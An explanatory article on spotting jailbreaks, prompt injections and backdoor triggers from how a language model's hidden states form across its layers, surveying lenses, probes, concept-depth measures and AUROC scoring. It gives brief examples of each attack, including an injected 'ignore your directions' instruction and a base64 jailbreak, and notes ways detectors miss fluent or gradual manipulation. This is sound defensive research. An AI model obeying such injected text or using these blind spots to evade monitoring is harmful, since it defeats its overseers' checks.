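# Detecting unusual or manipulated inputs from how a model's representations form across its layers

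## How does a representation form across a model's layers?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It makes each prediction by passing the input through a series of processing steps called layers. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 has 80. Anyone who runs such a model on their own hardware can record the intermediate result after every layer, and some researchers use these recordings to look for unusual or manipulated inputs. They reason that ordinary inputs produce a recognisable pattern across the layers. An input that breaks the pattern may have been manipulated, or it may just be unlike what the model usually handles. The approach is appealing because it's often unclear from the text of a prompt that it will lead a model to misbehave.

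### From text to hidden states

Software first splits the input into tokens. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), a token can be a word, part of a word or punctuation. The model then replaces each token's integer ID with a vector, a long list of numbers that encodes some of the token's meaning. In Llama-3-8B, each vector contains 4,096 numbers.

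The layers then revise the vectors in turn. A layer has two parts: attention heads, which carry information from one token's vector to another's, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector already there instead of replacing it. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this as

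$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the vector the model holds for one token after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, a final step turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* has nearly the same formula, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls it "intentionally schematic", since real models also rescale the vectors along the way. The additive structure survives that complication.

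*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. By their count, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Different pieces of information therefore have to overlap, so a researcher cannot expect to find a concept in a single entry of a hidden state.

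Each layer only adds to a token's hidden state, so subtracting the hidden state at one layer from the hidden state at the next gives what a single layer added. This difference is the displacement.

### What the layers do

Early layers tend to encode local, surface-level information and deeper ones integrate more abstract and contextual material, according to the summary of earlier work in *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026). Vedang Lad, Jin Hwa Lee and colleagues proposed a finer division in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). They hypothesise four stages of inference:

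- In detokenization, the earliest layers combine tokens with their neighbours, so that the fragments of a word come to stand for the word.
- In feature engineering, the next layers build up and refine features that the task or the subject matter calls for.
- In prediction ensembling, hidden states start to favour plausible next tokens. Lad and colleagues found "prediction neurons", which push particular tokens up, most densely at about 85% of the model's depth.
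- In residual sharpening, the last layers suppress what is no longer relevant. "Suppression neurons" become common here, and the probabilities concentrate on fewer tokens.

The main evidence comes from experiments that deliberately damage models. Lad and colleagues deleted layers, or swapped neighbouring ones, in models of 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checked whether the top prediction stayed correct. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy without retraining. Changes to the first and last layers did the most harm, while changes to the middle layers did little. An earlier experiment in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that deleting any layer except the first barely hurt prediction. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) draws the same conclusion from later studies, which found that many layers are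 redundant or make only small updates.

The evidence for the later stages is more direct. Lad and colleagues trained probes (small classifiers that detect one property from a model's internal values) on GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes on groups of neurons did better than the best single neuron, which is consistent with the idea that many neurons each contribute weakly to a prediction. Repeating a block of five layers in the second half of a model made its predictions more certain, as expected if those layers sharpen the output.

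This evidence supports a rough ordering better than it supports four sharply separated stages. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may occur in one layer and that individual tokens may take different paths. The NeurIPS version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), still presents the scheme as a hypothesis.

Other researchers have since divided the layers into different stages. Lombardo and colleagues tracked which directions in the residual stream carry information about the next token in eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They found three phases, which took up on average 20%, 59% and 21% of the depth. The middle phase, in which the model narrows down its candidates, was longer in deeper models, while the other two were hardly longer. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) proposes four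 stages for arithmetic word problems. The first, in which the model strips away the surface story, ended at 26–28% of the depth in a Llama model and in Gemma-2-9B, but at 48% in Qwen-2.5-14B. Finishing a stage at a given layer can therefore be late for one model and normal for another.

Detokenization is the best supported of the four. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) copied internal values from one run of a model into another run to see which parts mattered for assembling words. They traced the process in Llama2-7B to layer 1. Across twelve models, the process took one to five layers in those that encode token positions by rotation (RoPE) and five to ten in those that learn a separate vector for each position.

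Even within one model, predictions for different tokens in ordinary text settle at different depths. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tracked predictions through the layers of four open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They used the tuned lens, which applies a trained correction for each layer to turn an intermediate hidden state into a next-token prediction. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens in the language, such as "the" and "of". Later layers changed about 80% of those early predictions. Predictions of function words and punctuation settled at earlier layers than predictions of nouns and verbs. When the answer to a factual question was "New York City", the first token settled at a later layer than the tokens after it.

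A concept or prediction that forms late is therefore not a warning sign by itself, because harder material normally takes longer. When a prediction appears to form also depends on the tool used to read the hidden states. The logit lens applies the model's own final step to an intermediate hidden state without any correction, and in the two 32-billion-parameter models that Lombardo and colleagues plotted, it recovered almost nothing until the final phase. A trained lens already ranked the eventual token first at about 20% of positions after layer 1.

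### Kinds of input a detector might look for

Four kinds of input recur in this research, and they are easy to run together.

- A jailbreak is a prompt that aims to make a model comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer trains a model never to swear. A user asks it to play a sailor who has never heard of that rule.
- A prompt injection is an instruction in material the model processes, meant to override the task that the user or deployer set. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of a translation app. The text for translation tells the model to ignore its directions and to output a taunt instead.
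- A backdoor is hidden behaviour that somebody has trained into the model and that a particular trigger sets off. A model might answer normally until the word "marigold" appears, and then reply to everything with a weather forecast.
- An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which developers trained or calibrated a model or detector. If a detector's builders calibrated it on English business emails, a knitting pattern in Icelandic would qualify.

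The first three descriptions concern what somebody intends or has done to the model, whereas being out of distribution is a statistical property that an input can have by accident. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, shows how the categories overlap. Some jailbreaks encode a forbidden request in base64 or Pig Latin. The model can still decode the request, but its safety training did not cover text of that form, so the prompt is both a jailbreak and an out-of-distribution input. Other jailbreaks use role-play in fluent English, and attackers who search for prompts automatically can require the results to read like natural text, so these prompts may not look unusual.

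Backdoors can also overlap with jailbreaks, because an attacker who tampers with training data can plant a phrase that switches off refusals whenever a user types it. Injections and jailbreaks are harder to separate. IBM treats them as distinct techniques but notes that attackers use jailbreaking to get past safeguards against injection. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "jailbreak" for attacks by the system's primary user, which excludes an instruction that a stranger hid in a web page.

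These overlaps make experiments easy to misinterpret. A detector that measured only unfamiliarity would catch the base64 jailbreak, miss the fluent one, and wrongly flag the knitting pattern.

### The hypothesis, and where to look for the pattern

Min, Pham and Sun (2026) hypothesize in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* that on a clean input, hidden states change smoothly from layer to layer as the representation develops. They expect a jailbreak, prompt injection or backdoor trigger to cause abnormal jumps in these changes, because it has to turn the model toward different behaviour. More generally, manipulated inputs should depart from the pattern that ordinary inputs follow across the layers. A layer profile is the sequence of values that one measurement takes from the first layer to the last. Layerwise instability is a departure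 from the ordinary profile in where a representation forms, how clearly it forms or how abruptly it changes.

The deletion experiments make the premise plausible for the middle of the network. If a model can work without most of its middle layers, each of them normally contributes little, so a large displacement there should stand out. Large displacements are routine near the output, since Lad and colleagues found that the contributions of the feed-forward networks grow toward the final layers. A detector therefore has to compare each layer with the same layer's behaviour on a calibration set of ordinary inputs. Min and colleagues used 200 examples for this.

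An experiment by Gupta and colleagues lends some indirect support. They copied the hidden state from a run in which a model judged a sentence's sentiment into the same layer of a run in which it answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when the state was inserted in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was inserted past a transition layer. By that depth the hidden state evidently encodes the task, so an injection that replaces the task should leave some trace in it. The experiment does not imply that the trace would be abrupt, or larger than the one left by an odd but innocent request.

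A prompt of 500 tokens in a 32-layer model yields a grid of 16,000 hidden states, one for each token at each layer. Researchers can look for the pattern across layers or across tokens. To look across layers, they follow a single token from one layer to the next. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) does this for a chosen word, using the last fragment when a word spans several tokens. Min and colleagues follow the last token of the prompt. Attention heads draw only on the current token and earlier ones, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) explains, so only the last position has access to the whole prompt.

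Moving along the token axis means staying at one layer and going through the text token by token. An instruction buried in the middle of a long email might show up at its own position, but it can show up at the last token only if attention heads have carried its influence forward. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how heads recover information many layers after it was stored at another position. Jumps between layers and jumps between tokens are different events, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other.

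The detector needs access to the model's hidden states. A company that hosts a model can read them, and so can anyone running an open model. A customer who only gets text back from a commercial service cannot, and Min and colleagues exclude that setting from their work. Most published experiments use open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, and their results may not carry over to larger, closed models.

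### How researchers score a detector

A detector of this sort boils an input down to one number and raises an alarm when the number exceeds a threshold. Suppose four bad inputs score 9, 7, 6 and 3, and five ordinary ones score 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1. The true-positive rate is the share of bad inputs that set off the alarm. The false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that do so wrongly. Both depend on the threshold:

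| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 5.5 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 2.5 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the detector performs without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random bad input scores above a random ordinary one. The four bad inputs and five ordinary ones in the example make 20 pairs. The bad input that scored 9 is above all five ordinary ones, those that scored 7 and 6 are each above four, and the one that scored 3 is above two. The bad input therefore scores higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector 1.0. For comparison, a probe that Busigin and Pinter built to tell from early layers whether a word's representation had formed properly reached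 0.94 to 0.97.

A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still perform poorly at the strict thresholds an operator might want. In the example, avoiding every false alarm means missing three of the four bad inputs. Operators also have to choose the threshold before they know which attacks they will face. Min and colleagues set theirs using only clean examples, so that 10% of those examples would score above it. This fixes the intended false-positive rate, but the true-positive rate stays unknown until someone tests the detector on real attacks.

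## How can formation depth and clarity be measured?

Researchers have proposed several numerical measures for testing whether a manipulated input forms its representation late, weakly or in jumps. Some can be computed for a single input, but others are defined only for a collection of inputs, so a detector that judges one prompt at a time cannot use them directly.

### Prediction depth and concept depth

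*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) describes an early measure for image classifiers, called prediction depth. At every layer, an image's hidden state is compared with those of the training images, and the 30 nearest ones vote on the label. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which every vote matches the classifier's final answer. For example, if a six-layer classifier labels a picture "cat" and the votes run dog, cat, dog, cat, cat, cat, the prediction depth is 4 rather than 2, because the vote returns to dog at layer 3.

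Mislabelled and visually confusing images had greater prediction depths. Late predictions were less often correct and varied more between retrained copies of the same classifier. Baldock and colleagues also found that a smaller change to the pixels was enough to alter a late prediction. This links late predictions to ease of attack, but they measured ordinary images, so it does not establish that predictions for attacked images settle late.

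Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, applied a similar idea to nine language models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. At every layer, they trained a separate linear probe to answer a yes-or-no question about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. If $\alpha_i$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $i$ of a model with $d$ layers, the ratio $\beta_i = \alpha_i / \alpha_{i-1}$ gives the improvement from one layer to the next. They used it to define two points:

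$$\text{jumping point} = \min\{i/d : \beta_i \geq 1.1\}, \qquad \text{converging point} = \max\{i/d : |\beta_i - 1| < 0.03\}$$

The jumping point is the first layer at which accuracy is at least 10% higher than at the previous layer. The converging point is meant to mark where accuracy levels off, but the formula, taken literally, gives the last layer at which accuracy changes by less than 3%. If the curve stays flat to the end, that is the final layer rather than the start of the plateau.

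The accuracy of probes for distinguishing true from false statements about the locations of cities rose sharply in the lower layers. On StrategyQA, whose questions take several steps of reasoning, probe accuracy did not reliably exceed 0.7 at any layer. Within a model family, accuracy tended to level off earlier in larger models.

Representations can form late for reasons other than an attack. In a side experiment, Jin and colleagues put a meaningless "aaa" or "bbb" in front of each input to Gemma-2B, and probe accuracy rose at later layers than before. Storing the model's weights at 8-bit precision had a similar effect. Anyone who wants to treat late formation as suspicious would have to calibrate on the exact version of the model in use, and might still flag a harmless prompt that begins with stray characters.

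### The Concept Allocation Zone

*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) offers a more detailed set of measures. Henry uses the term "concept allocation zone" for the stretch of layers over which a concept becomes readable. Interpretability researchers often look instead for the one layer at which the concept is easiest to read. The second version of the paper, from August 2026, corrects or withdraws much of the first, from May.

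The measurements start from 250 pairs of texts for each of seven concepts: credibility, certainty, causation, temporal order, sentiment, negation and moral valence. In each pair, one text expresses the concept and the other does not. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the pairs. Henry ran them through 35 open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters and recorded the last token's hidden state after each layer.

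The main measure is separation, which compares the distance between the two sets of texts with the spread inside each set:

$$S(\ell)=\frac{\lVert \bar h_A^{(\ell)}-\bar h_B^{(\ell)}\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_A^{(\ell)}+\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_B^{(\ell)}\right)}}$$

Here $\bar h_A^{(\ell)}$ and $\bar h_B^{(\ell)}$ are the average hidden states of the two sets at layer $\ell$, and $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ is the variance within a set, summed over all dimensions. If the averages are 6 units apart and each set has a spread of 3, the separation is 2. Doubling the spread to 6 reduces the separation to 1. Because the denominator combines variance from all directions, a few dimensions with very large variance can keep the separation low even when the concept is easy to read in another direction. Henry therefore warns that two layers with equal separation may not be equally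 easy to classify.

Coherence measures how far the hidden states vary along a single direction:

$$C(\ell)=\frac{\lambda_1^{(\ell)}}{\sum_i \lambda_i^{(\ell)}}$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the variances of the pooled hidden states from both sets along their principal directions, and $\lambda_1$ is the largest. A coherence of 0.6 means that one direction accounts for 60% of the variance. That direction may be unrelated to the concept. If the texts differ mainly in length, coherence could be high while separation is close to zero, so coherence is informative only alongside separation.

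Velocity is the change in separation from one layer to the next, after some smoothing:

$$v(\ell)=\tilde S(\ell)-\tilde S(\ell-1)$$

where $\tilde S(\ell)$ is the average of the separation at layer $\ell$ and its two neighbours. It is positive while the concept is becoming easier to read and negative while it is fading. For a detector of abrupt changes the smoothing has a cost, because it turns a one-layer spike of height 3 into a bump of height 1 spread over three layers.

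When the separation curve has a single peak, velocity sets the limits of the zone. The zone starts at the first layer where velocity exceeds half its maximum for at least two layers in a row, and ends where velocity turns negative for two layers in a row. This rule finds only the surroundings of the highest peak, so Henry uses another one for curves with several. It cuts the curve at the low points between peaks. A peak counts if it rises above the higher of its neighbouring low points by at least 0.5% of the curve's maximum, and the rule merges two zones if the dip between them is shallower than 3% of that maximum. The first zone starts at the first layer and the last one ends at the final layer, so every layer belongs to some zone. A score then grades how pronounced each zone is:

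$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{prominence}}{\bar S}\times\left(1+\frac{C(\ell_{\text{peak}})}{\bar C}\right)\times\sqrt{\frac{\text{width}}{N}}$$

Prominence is the height of the peak above the higher of its two neighbouring low points, $\bar S$ and $\bar C$ are the average separation and coherence over all layers, and $N$ is the number of layers. For example, a zone would score 0.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 if it had a prominence of 0.6 in a model with an average separation of 1.2, its coherence at the peak equalled the model's average, and it spanned 8 of 32 layers. Henry calls zones above 0.5 "major" and those below 0.05 "gentle".

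Across the 35 models, a concept had 2.20 zones per model on average. In Pythia-1.4B, temporal order peaked at layer 4 and again at layer 12 of 24. The separating direction usually differed between the two depths. In 34 cases with a shallow and a deep peak, the average cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.12 to 0.41 depending on the concept, where 1 would mean the same direction. The number of zones depends heavily on the prominence threshold. For the seven concepts in GPT-2-XL, lowering the threshold from 10% to 0.5% raised the total from 7 zones to 10, though causation still had a single zone covering all 48 layers.

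When a concept has several peaks, "the layer at which it forms" is ambiguous, even on ordinary text. Negation in GPT-2-XL has zones at layers 13 and 19, with scores of 0.44 and 0.41. If a researcher took the stronger zone as the formation depth, a slight change in the texts could move the measurement from layer 13 to layer 19 even if nothing was wrong with them.

The framework came with seven predictions, which Henry published before running the full analysis. None of them is about unusual or manipulated inputs, and Henry tested none of them as a detector. The second version does not confirm any:

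| Prediction | Verdict in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Removing a concept works best in the middle of its zone | Not supported |
| Concepts form in a similar order in different models | Not supported |
| More abstract concepts have wider zones | Exploratory, too few concepts |
| Late loss of separation follows from the structure of the output vocabulary | Not testable as stated |
| Representations in different models match best at similar depths | Deferred to other work |
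| Shallow peaks reflect individual words, deep peaks their combination | Not supported |
| Architecture matters more than size for the number of peaks | Indeterminate |

The first version counted the match between models at similar depths as supported and the common order as partially supported. For the order, it gave a median rank correlation of 0.47 between each model and the consensus, but the recalculation gave 0.05, which is indistinguishable from no agreement. A companion study with 17 concepts found a moderate correlation of 0.40, and part of the difference comes from how one chooses the main zone. A formation depth measured on one model is therefore at best a rough guide to the depth in another.

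Henry also withdrew a claim that the shift from a shallow to a deep representation is abrupt. A later check found that the low points in separation did not reliably coincide with changes in the concept's direction. Detection is one of the project's aims. *Enter The Concept Allocation Zone (CAZ)* describes reliable probes as the prerequisite for a security layer but does not test such a layer.

### When does a prediction settle?

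With the logit lens or the tuned lens, a researcher reads a next-token prediction at every layer and looks for the layer after which the prediction stops changing. Neither method requires a chosen concept or pairs of texts.

The logit lens is a short formula:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and the matrix $W_U$ converts the model's last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each layer adds to the running sum, so applying the formula early is equivalent to setting the remaining layers' contributions to zero. This assumes that the hidden state is already in the format the output step requires, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability methods, calls this assumption the method's critical weakness.

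In some models the assumption fails badly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* reports that the logit lens's average prediction in GPT-Neo-2.7B differed from the model's final average prediction by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token at more than half the layers was often the input token. Gupta and colleagues found that rare tokens dominated the readings from early layers, most likely because they make up most of the vocabulary.

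The tuned lens adds a correction before the same final step:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

For each layer, researchers train a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ to transform the layer's representation so that it decodes to probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The vector approximates what the remaining layers add on average, and the matrix converts between the formats of different layers. The model itself does not change. Training the matrices and vectors for all layers took less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

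The tuned lens improves on the logit lens most in the early and middle layers. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), which reports results for a 12-layer model on 204,800 tokens, the logit lens ranked the correct next token first 17.0% of the time after the eighth layer, compared with 24.6% for the tuned lens. Both reached 39.0% after the last layer, where there is nothing left to correct. Because the tuned lens learns its correction from ordinary text, an unusual reading on an unusual input may come from the lens rather than the model.

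With either lens, one can define a settling layer in the same way as prediction depth. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) uses the earliest layer from which the top-ranked token equals the final one and stays equal:

$$\ell^\star=\min\{\ell : \hat v^{(k)}=\hat v^{(L)} \text{ for all } k\geq \ell\}$$

where $\hat v^{(k)}$ is the top-ranked token at layer $k$ and $L$ is the last layer. A test in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* suggests that the number captures some kind of difficulty. In Pythia-12B, questions that settled late under the tuned lens had also taken more training steps to learn. The rank correlations on 11 tasks ran from 0.16 to 0.66. With the logit lens, two of them were negative.

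Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, compare whole probability distributions instead of the top-ranked token. They apply the logit lens at each layer and compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final distribution, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. A token's settling depth is the first layer at which the divergence falls to 0.5 or below:

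$$c_t=\min\Big\{\ell : \min_{j\leq \ell} D_{t,j}\leq 0.5\Big\}$$

The inner minimum is meant to make the definition strict, but it doesn't change the result, because the running minimum first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the divergence itself. A prediction that comes close to its final form, moves away and returns therefore counts as settled the first time it comes close. For example, if the divergences over five layers were 0.9, 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 and 0, the settling depth would be 2, even though the prediction moves far away again at layer 3. The stricter rule from *Dancing Tokens* would give 4 with the same threshold. The change at layer 3 might be the most interesting part for someone looking for abrupt changes.

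Late settling was associated with more errors in the image classifiers but, on average, with fewer in reasoning models. Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models of 20 to 120 billion parameters on difficult mathematics and science questions, and counted the tokens in each response that settled in roughly the last 15% of the layers. Responses with a larger share of these tokens tended to be right more often. The correlation averaged 0.69, but ranged from −0.66 to 0.98 across combinations of model and benchmark. *Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar definition and notes that it selects too many tokens to discriminate well by itself.

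Word frequency also affects how late a prediction converges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), predictions in a group of small models converged at 61–90% of the depth, and predictions of rare words converged later in every model. The gap between rare and frequent words was 0.4 layers in Pythia-70M and 7 layers in Pythia-1.4B. The gap remained under the tuned lens, so a poor lens can't explain it. A prompt full of chemical names could therefore look slow to settle just because its words are rare.

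Probes and lenses can also find the same content at different depths. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) compares them on three text-classification datasets. A linear probe separated the classes best in the early to middle layers, but the hidden states aligned with the output words for those classes only in the final layers.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has pairs of prompts, one expressing a concept and the other not, and adds a strange suffix to a copy of each prompt. The researcher then computes the separation at each layer of an eight-layer model, once for the ordinary prompts and once for the altered ones. The numbers in this example are invented.

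| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Altered | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Three simple summaries describe each layer profile.

- *First layer at half the peak.* Half of the ordinary peak is 1.0, which the ordinary prompts first reach at layer 4. Half of the altered peak is 0.65, which the altered prompts reach at layer 5. The concept forms one layer later.
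- *Peak height.* The peaks are 2.0 and 1.3, so the concept is about a third less distinct in the altered prompts. Both peaks fall at layer 6.
- *Loss after the peak.* The ordinary prompts drop from 2.0 to 1.8, a loss of 10%. The altered ones drop from 1.3 to 0.6, a loss of 54%.

The choice of rule affects the first summary. With a fixed threshold of 1.0 for both sets, the altered prompts would reach it at layer 6, two layers after the ordinary ones. The velocity rule for single-peaked curves would start the zones at layers 3 and 4. No single rule is correct, and a one-layer delay would be hard to distinguish from the differences between ordinary tasks.

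The largest rise between neighbouring layers is smaller in the altered prompts (0.5) than in the ordinary ones (0.7). The clearer difference is the drop right after the peak, which is 0.5 in the altered prompts and only 0.1 in the ordinary ones. Some loss after the peak is normal, though. *Capsule Lens* (2026) tracked textual concepts in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that they generally become more entangled with each other toward the later layers, most of all concepts about individual words. A detector would therefore need a baseline of how much loss is usual for each concept and model.

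### From two groups to one input

The separation formula in the worked example cannot be applied to a single new prompt. Each entry in the table compares a group of prompts that express the concept with a group that do not, but with a single prompt there is no second group and no average to subtract.

A difference between groups may also be little help in judging any one member. A peak of 1.3 for the altered group could mean that every altered prompt expresses the concept somewhat faintly, or that most look normal and a few have lost the concept entirely. Concept signals are uneven in ordinary data too. According to *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), separability generally grows with depth, but only some of a concept's token-level signals ever clearly exceed those from texts without the concept. In many settings, a substantial share of texts with the concept still contained at least one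 token with such a signal.

A detector therefore needs a score that exists for a single input at every layer. The simplest is the projection on a concept direction:

$$s_\ell(x)=u_\ell\cdot\big(h_\ell(x)-m_\ell\big)$$

Here $u_\ell$ is a unit vector pointing from the average of the texts without the concept to the average of those with it, and $m_\ell$ is the midpoint between the two averages. The researcher needs labelled groups to find the direction, but can then score each new prompt individually. One can always combine these scores into a group measure, but cannot recover individual scores from a group measure. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) scores each text for mathematical concepts in four models and combines the scores into an AUROC for each layer. For the last token's vector, the AUROC was no better than guessing before the first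 layer (0.49–0.50), rose to 0.65–0.67 after one layer, and kept rising over about the first quarter of the depth.

A projection measures only a concept chosen in advance, and its score can partly reflect a text's word choice. In the same experiments, scores from hidden states averaged over all tokens had a rank correlation of 0.55–0.67 with simple word statistics, compared with 0.19–0.27 for scores from the last token alone.

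The concept direction also changes with depth. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) compared the direction at the start and end of each concept's main zone for 17 concepts in 29 models. The average cosine was 0.285, or an angle of about 73 degrees. Estimation error alone would have left the cosine near 0.97, so it can't explain the change. At a cosine of 0.285, a shift of 10 units along the end direction would measure only 2.85 along the start direction, so each layer needs its own direction.

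Another candidate is the margin, the distance from a hidden state to the boundary that a trained probe draws between two classes:

$$m_\ell(x)=\frac{w_\ell\cdot h_\ell(x)+b_\ell}{\lVert w_\ell\rVert}$$

The probe's weights $w_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$ come from labelled examples, and the margin's sign shows which side of the boundary the input falls on. Researchers can track the margin across layers as a profile. But a hidden state can move any distance parallel to the boundary without changing its margin, so a very strange hidden state may have an average margin. The boundary's accuracy also depends on the quality of the labelled examples, and a large margin is not good evidence that the probe is right when the hidden state is far from those examples.

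Min and colleagues build their detector on displacement, which can be measured without specifying a concept or labeling data. However, it can miss gradual change. If a manipulated prompt shifts the hidden state by one extra unit in the same direction at each of eight layers, the state ends up eight units from where it would have been, but no single step looks large. A large displacement also doesn't show what changed, and a harmless prompt that suddenly switches language might produce one.

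The fourth option is a lens prediction, such as the settling layer or the probability of a particular answer at each depth. The tuned-lens paper used the path of these probabilities to look for prompt injections. A lens can show only what the vocabulary can express, and Henry points out that no single word corresponds to credibility or refusal. *PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token at all. An injected instruction could therefore influence the model for several layers before the lens predictions change.

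All four scores depend on which token the researcher reads. Henry, who used only the last token, cites a study in which models encoded harmfulness at the last token of the user's instruction and refusal at the last token of the text that follows it. A detector that reads only one of these positions could miss the other signal.

Single-input profiles are also less smooth than group averages. Suppose an ordinary prompt has projections of 0.2, 1.1, 0.4, 0.9, 1.6, 2.0, 1.9 and 1.7 at layers 1 through 8. The peak is 2.0, and the projection first reaches half the peak at layer 2 because of a brief spike. Requiring the projection to stay above half the peak moves the formation depth to layer 5, which looks more sensible. But if an injected instruction had caused the spike, the same rule would have discarded the evidence of it.

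## Does the layer profile change when an input is merely unfamiliar?

An unusual layer profile is weak evidence of tampering if a typo, a rare word or an unexpected subject disturbs the profile as much as an attack does. Researchers have measured the effects of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it receives, across the layers of language models and image classifiers.

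### The depth at which an odd sentence stands out

In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) asked whether different kinds of odd sentences stand out at different layers. They studied the 12-layer versions of three older language models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

1. Run about 1,000 ordinary sentences through the model and record every token's hidden state after every layer.
2. At each layer, fit a Gaussian to these hidden states. This is a bell curve, here in 768 dimensions. Its centre $\mu_\ell$ is the average hidden state, and its covariance matrix $\Sigma_\ell$ records how much the hidden states vary in each direction.
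3. For each token of a new sentence, calculate how improbable its hidden state is under that layer's bell curve.
4. Add up the results for all the tokens in the sentence.

The score for one token is

$$G_\ell=-\log p(h_\ell\mid\mu_\ell,\Sigma_\ell)=\tfrac12 d_\ell^2+\text{constant},\qquad d_\ell=\sqrt{(h_\ell-\mu_\ell)^\top\Sigma_\ell^{-1}(h_\ell-\mu_\ell)}$$

where $d_\ell$ is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the average scaled by how much ordinary examples vary in each direction. For example, suppose a hidden state lies 6 units from the average. If ordinary hidden states have a spread of 2 units in that direction, the Mahalanobis distance is 3. If they have a spread of 6, it is only 1.

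Li and colleagues scored pairs of nearly identical sentences, one normal and one odd, and checked whether the odd one scored higher. On BLiMP, a set of 67,000 such pairs, RoBERTa's best layer got 83% right. The best layer was the 11th in RoBERTa, the 9th in BERT and the 6th in XLNet. Accuracy dropped sharply at the last layer in all three.

They then used 12 smaller sets of pairs to compare three kinds of oddity in RoBERTa:

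| Kind of oddity | Example | Where it stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong form of a word | "The cats won't eating the food" | From about layers 3–4 |
| Wrong kind of word | "The cats won't bake the food" | From about layer 9 |
| Unlikely event | "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime" | At no layer |

When Li and colleagues blanked out the critical word in sentences about unlikely events, like the one about the sheriffs, RoBERTa gave the normal word a higher probability than the odd one in 94% of pairs. The Gaussian score was correct for only 48.5% of the pairs, which is no better than guessing. A model can therefore treat two inputs differently without this measure detecting the difference at any layer.

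The ordering by depth is also less general than it appears in the table. One of the sets with the wrong kind of word stood out in early layers, as the grammatical errors did. In BERT and XLNet, only the grammatical errors stood out at all. Most of the sets had only 30 to 120 pairs.

In the lower layers of all three models, the score mostly tracked how rare a word was, because rare words have hidden states far from the average. The calibration set also affected accuracy, which was 84% on BLiMP when the 1,000 sentences came from fiction but just under 80% when they came from academic writing.

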